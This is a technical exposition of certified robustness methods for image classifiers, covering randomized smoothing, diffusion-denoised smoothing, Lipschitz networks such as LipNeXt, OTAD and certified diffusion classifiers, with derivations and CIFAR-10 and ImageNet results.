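A better attack could lower any of the accuracies reported for purifiers and generative classifiers. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change to a particular image within a set distance, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, alters the classifier's answer. It holds against PGD, AutoAttack and any future attack limited to that distance.

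Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and can also certify at a given radius. The label must be correct as well as certified because a certificate only shows that the label is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a classifier that mislabels an image can also be certified to mislabel everything near it. A defense's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a lower limit, and its accuracy measured under attack.

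### What a certificate leaves open

For the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the certified distance is the score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weight vector. The score is 0.5, and the 3,072 weights of ±0.01 have an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554. No change to the image with an ℓ2 length below 0.5/0.554 ≈ 0.90 can bring the score to zero.

Deep networks have no such formula. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network resists every change within a given radius is NP-complete, and the known methods can take impractically long on large networks. The practical alternatives either certify a smaller radius than the true one or change the classifier so that a proof becomes easy.

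A certificate doesn't cover larger budgets or new threat models. *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested a network whose design allows ℓ∞ certificates. The network classified 56.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 1.0% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, a larger change than a small ℓ∞ radius allows.

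### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a new one that always gives the answer f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class. If p is above one half, the new classifier's answer can't change within the ℓ2 radius

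R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker adds a change δ. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f gives the winning answer on a share p of the original cloud, and has to assume the least favorable arrangement of the rest. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, placed Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the center of the cloud. After the move, the winning class keeps a share of

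Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.25 reduces the share from 90% to at least 61%. The share reaches 50% when ‖δ‖ = R. Without further knowledge of f, nobody can prove a larger radius.

For a linear classifier, the result is exact. Noise with σ = 0.25 gives the cat's score a standard deviation of about 0.139, so the score of 0.5 is 3.61 standard deviations from the boundary. The formula gives 0.25 × 3.61 ≈ 0.90, the same as the direct calculation.

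The proof assumes nothing about f and uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. But the radii are small. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 length of ε × √3,072, or about 55.4ε, so the certificate covers ℓ∞ changes of up to R/55.4.

| Share of noisy copies, p | ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 | ℓ∞ budget covered on a CIFAR image |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.3/255 |
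| 90% | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 3.6/255 |

Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At σ = 1, where the noise's standard deviation equals the whole brightness range, that would require a p of about 96%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work in which this conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ gave state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates, although it looks crude. Noise with another distribution can certify a different distance measure, as Laplace noise does for ℓ1, but the defender has to choose the noise before knowing the attack.

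### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

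The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance per image of certifying too large a radius. The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower limit for p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours on a single GPU. Classifying without a certificate needs far fewer copies of each image. With 100 copies, classifying an ImageNet image took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of clean images. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with changes smaller than the certified radius.

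An ordinary network usually can't recognize images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies of clean images, which still counts as clean-only training. Their 2019 ImageNet classifiers reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. A change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by about 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8.

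### Certificates from a diffusion denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a special classifier. They added the noise, removed it with a published diffusion model, and passed the result to a published image classifier. The two networks together serve as f, so the same proof applies, and no step uses an adversarial example.

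DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, while this method uses one. The single step produces a blurry but mostly faithful image. Many steps produce a sharper image, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model may fill in details that belong to another class. A single step is also much faster, which matters because each certificate requires denoising thousands of copies of the image.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. It fell to 54.3% at a radius of 1.0 and to 13.1% at 3.0, where specially trained classifiers did better. Carlini and colleagues think that heavy noise makes the denoiser invent content.

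The method's CIFAR-10 classifier was first trained on a large ImageNet collection, and this extra data helped. With a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a distance of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Training the smaller classifier further on denoised copies of clean images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%, so the extra data isn't essential.

The figures at different radii come from different noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet system certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 67.8% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, but its clean accuracy drops from 82.8% to 77.1%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same system and chooses the noise level separately for each image, which gives strong results at both small and large radii. The proof would fail if an attacker could change the noise level by changing the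 image, so the choice must also be stable.

According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the denoising diffusion model misestimates the noise, which hurts the classifier most at large radii. Retraining the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

### Networks with a speed limit

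A Lipschitz network provides certificates without random copies. Its scores change by at most L times the change in the input, for a known constant L:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the whole list of scores moves by a distance D, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2 · D. The answer therefore can't change within the ℓ2 radius

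R = margin / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, a cat score of 1.2 and a dog score of 0.5, the radius is 0.7/1.41 ≈ 0.49. One pass through the network gives both the answer and the certificate, and the guarantee holds with certainty. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also states the margin argument for other distances, though most current work on images uses ℓ2.

Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant if they use standard layers other than attention, but the easy estimate, which multiplies together the largest stretch each layer can cause, is far too high. For twenty layers that each at most double a distance, it gives L = 2²⁰, about a million, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007. The network may be much less sensitive than this, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

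Designers therefore build layers that never increase distances. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Some add a penalty that keeps the weights close to orthogonal, which doesn't strictly guarantee L = 1. Others calculate an orthogonal matrix from freely adjustable numbers, or change the training algorithm so that every update keeps the matrix orthogonal. The training loss must also reward large margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny distances.

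Attention layers, the main component of transformers, don't fit this scheme. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input values grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The strongest recent Lipschitz results come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Their network combines neighboring parts of the image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down, which preserves distances exactly. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges can preserve all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Training updates the network's orthogonal matrices directly, which takes little enough computation to allow networks of one and two billion parameters.

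On ImageNet, the largest network has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), up from a previous best of 40.7%. A second network, trained for a radius of 1.0, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 37% at a radius of 1.0 in 2019, though only with high probability and with far more computation per image.

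Such networks never train on an attack, but their developers choose a distance measure and a target radius in advance. LipNeXt's ImageNet training used a maximum ℓ2 radius 1.5 times the one in the test, so training covered the test's budget, though it included none of the attack algorithms. The certificate is valid whether or not training covered that budget.

### OTAD has a smoothness argument but no certificates

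OTAD is designed to have the stability of a Lipschitz network without the loss of clean accuracy. It relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one set of points onto another with the smallest total squared distance. Under suitable conditions, the optimal map is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances within a small region by only a limited factor.

1. Train an ordinary residual network or transformer on clean images, with weight decay or a penalty that discourages each block from moving the features far. The map from training images to their features then approximates an optimal transport map.
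2. For a new image, find the ten most similar training images and look up their features.
3. Solve an optimization problem for a feature of the new image that fits a smooth function through those ten known points.
4. Classify this feature.

A faster version replaces the solver in the third step with a neural network, cutting the time per CIFAR-10 image from 1.96 to 0.005 seconds.

All of OTAD's robust accuracies are measured empirically. Gai and colleagues argue theoretically for local smoothness and prove a bound on the sensitivity of attention layers when the input is limited in size, but they don't certify a radius for any image. The search for similar images is probably one obstacle to certification, because a small change to the input can replace one of the ten neighbors, and the method then solves a new problem whose answer may be quite different.

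In the CIFAR-10 tests, all with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a small network judged which images were similar.

| OTAD version | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, ResNet for the search | PGD with BPDA | 91.2% | 86.1% |
| Fast version, ResNet for the search | AutoAttack | 91.1% | 76.3% |
| Solver, ResNet for the search | PGD on the search network | 91.2% | 9.5% |
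| Solver, attention layer for the search | PGD on the search network | 60.6% | 49.6% |

The third row is the relevant one for a white-box attacker. Once the attack makes the search return the wrong neighbors, a smooth function through their features doesn't help. Gai and colleagues say the system is difficult to attack when the attacker doesn't know the search network, but a white-box attacker does. OTAD can't drop that network either, because searching by plain ℓ2 distance reduced clean accuracy to about 42%.

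### Certified diffusion classifiers

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that a diffusion classifier's outputs are Lipschitz, because each one is an average over Gaussian noise. The bound on the Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but it can never certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.39. The average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.156, which covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.7/255.

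To get larger radii, they applied randomized smoothing. The original classifier expects clean images, so they derived a version that estimates how probable a noisy image is under each class. This version first estimates the clean image, then adds heavier noise at many levels and checks which class label brings the model's new estimates closest to the first one.

This version needs no data beyond CIFAR-10 but a great deal of computation. Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes takes at least 100 million network calls. Using the same noise for all classes allows far fewer levels, because the random errors largely cancel when the classes are compared.

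| Defense, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Certified at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 75.0% | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| The same, classifier trained further on denoised images | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | 91.2% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | 92.7% | 68.6% (at 0.28) | 55.8% (at 0.42) |

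The last row comes from a LipNeXt model trained with extra synthetic images. Its radii differ slightly from those in the other rows, but it certifies about 15 points less at 0.42 than the diffusion classifier does at the larger radius of 0.5. Chen and colleagues tested 512 images, so their figures have a margin of error of about four points.

The diffusion classifier certified 38.3% of ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64×64 pixels, at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' method certified 30.7% at the same radius with a small classifier and no extra data. Trying all 1,000 labels on every copy would take too long, so the diffusion classifier first discards unlikely labels in a quick pass.

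### Why certified accuracy is lower than measured accuracy

At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy measured under attack can be small. The plain diffusion classifier from the 2023 work kept 76.95% accuracy under attack, about six points above the 70.7% certified accuracy of a related smoothed classifier. In Gai and colleagues' tests, a small ResNet-18 trained adversarially on ℓ2 attacks scored 71.7% under AutoAttack. The smoothed classifier, which was never trained on attacks, therefore has a guaranteed accuracy about as high as the ResNet-18's measured accuracy, although larger adversarially trained networks do better.

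Part of any such gap arises because the proofs assume the worst case. Smoothing uses only the share of votes and assumes the worst decision boundary consistent with it, while a Lipschitz certificate assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate in the worst direction over the whole distance. Real networks are usually less sensitive than that, which is why many images are robust even without a certificate. The rest of the gap may come from weak attacks, like those that made "Ensemble everything everywhere" look more robust than it was. Zhang and colleagues, who broke that defense, list only adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as established approaches to robustness.

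The gap is much wider against ℓ∞ attacks, mainly because an ℓ2 certificate that covers them must also cover many changes an ℓ∞ attacker isn't allowed to make. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which is also enough to turn a white pixel completely black, since changing three values by 1 gives a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. Chen and colleagues' certified accuracy is already down to 38.2% at a radius of 1.0 and can only be lower at 1.74, while the best adversarially trained network scores about 75% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

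On ImageNet, an attack with a budget of 4/255 can move an image an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. With the strongest noise that Carlini and colleagues used and 10,000 noisy copies per image, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.2, so it can't certify any image at that budget.
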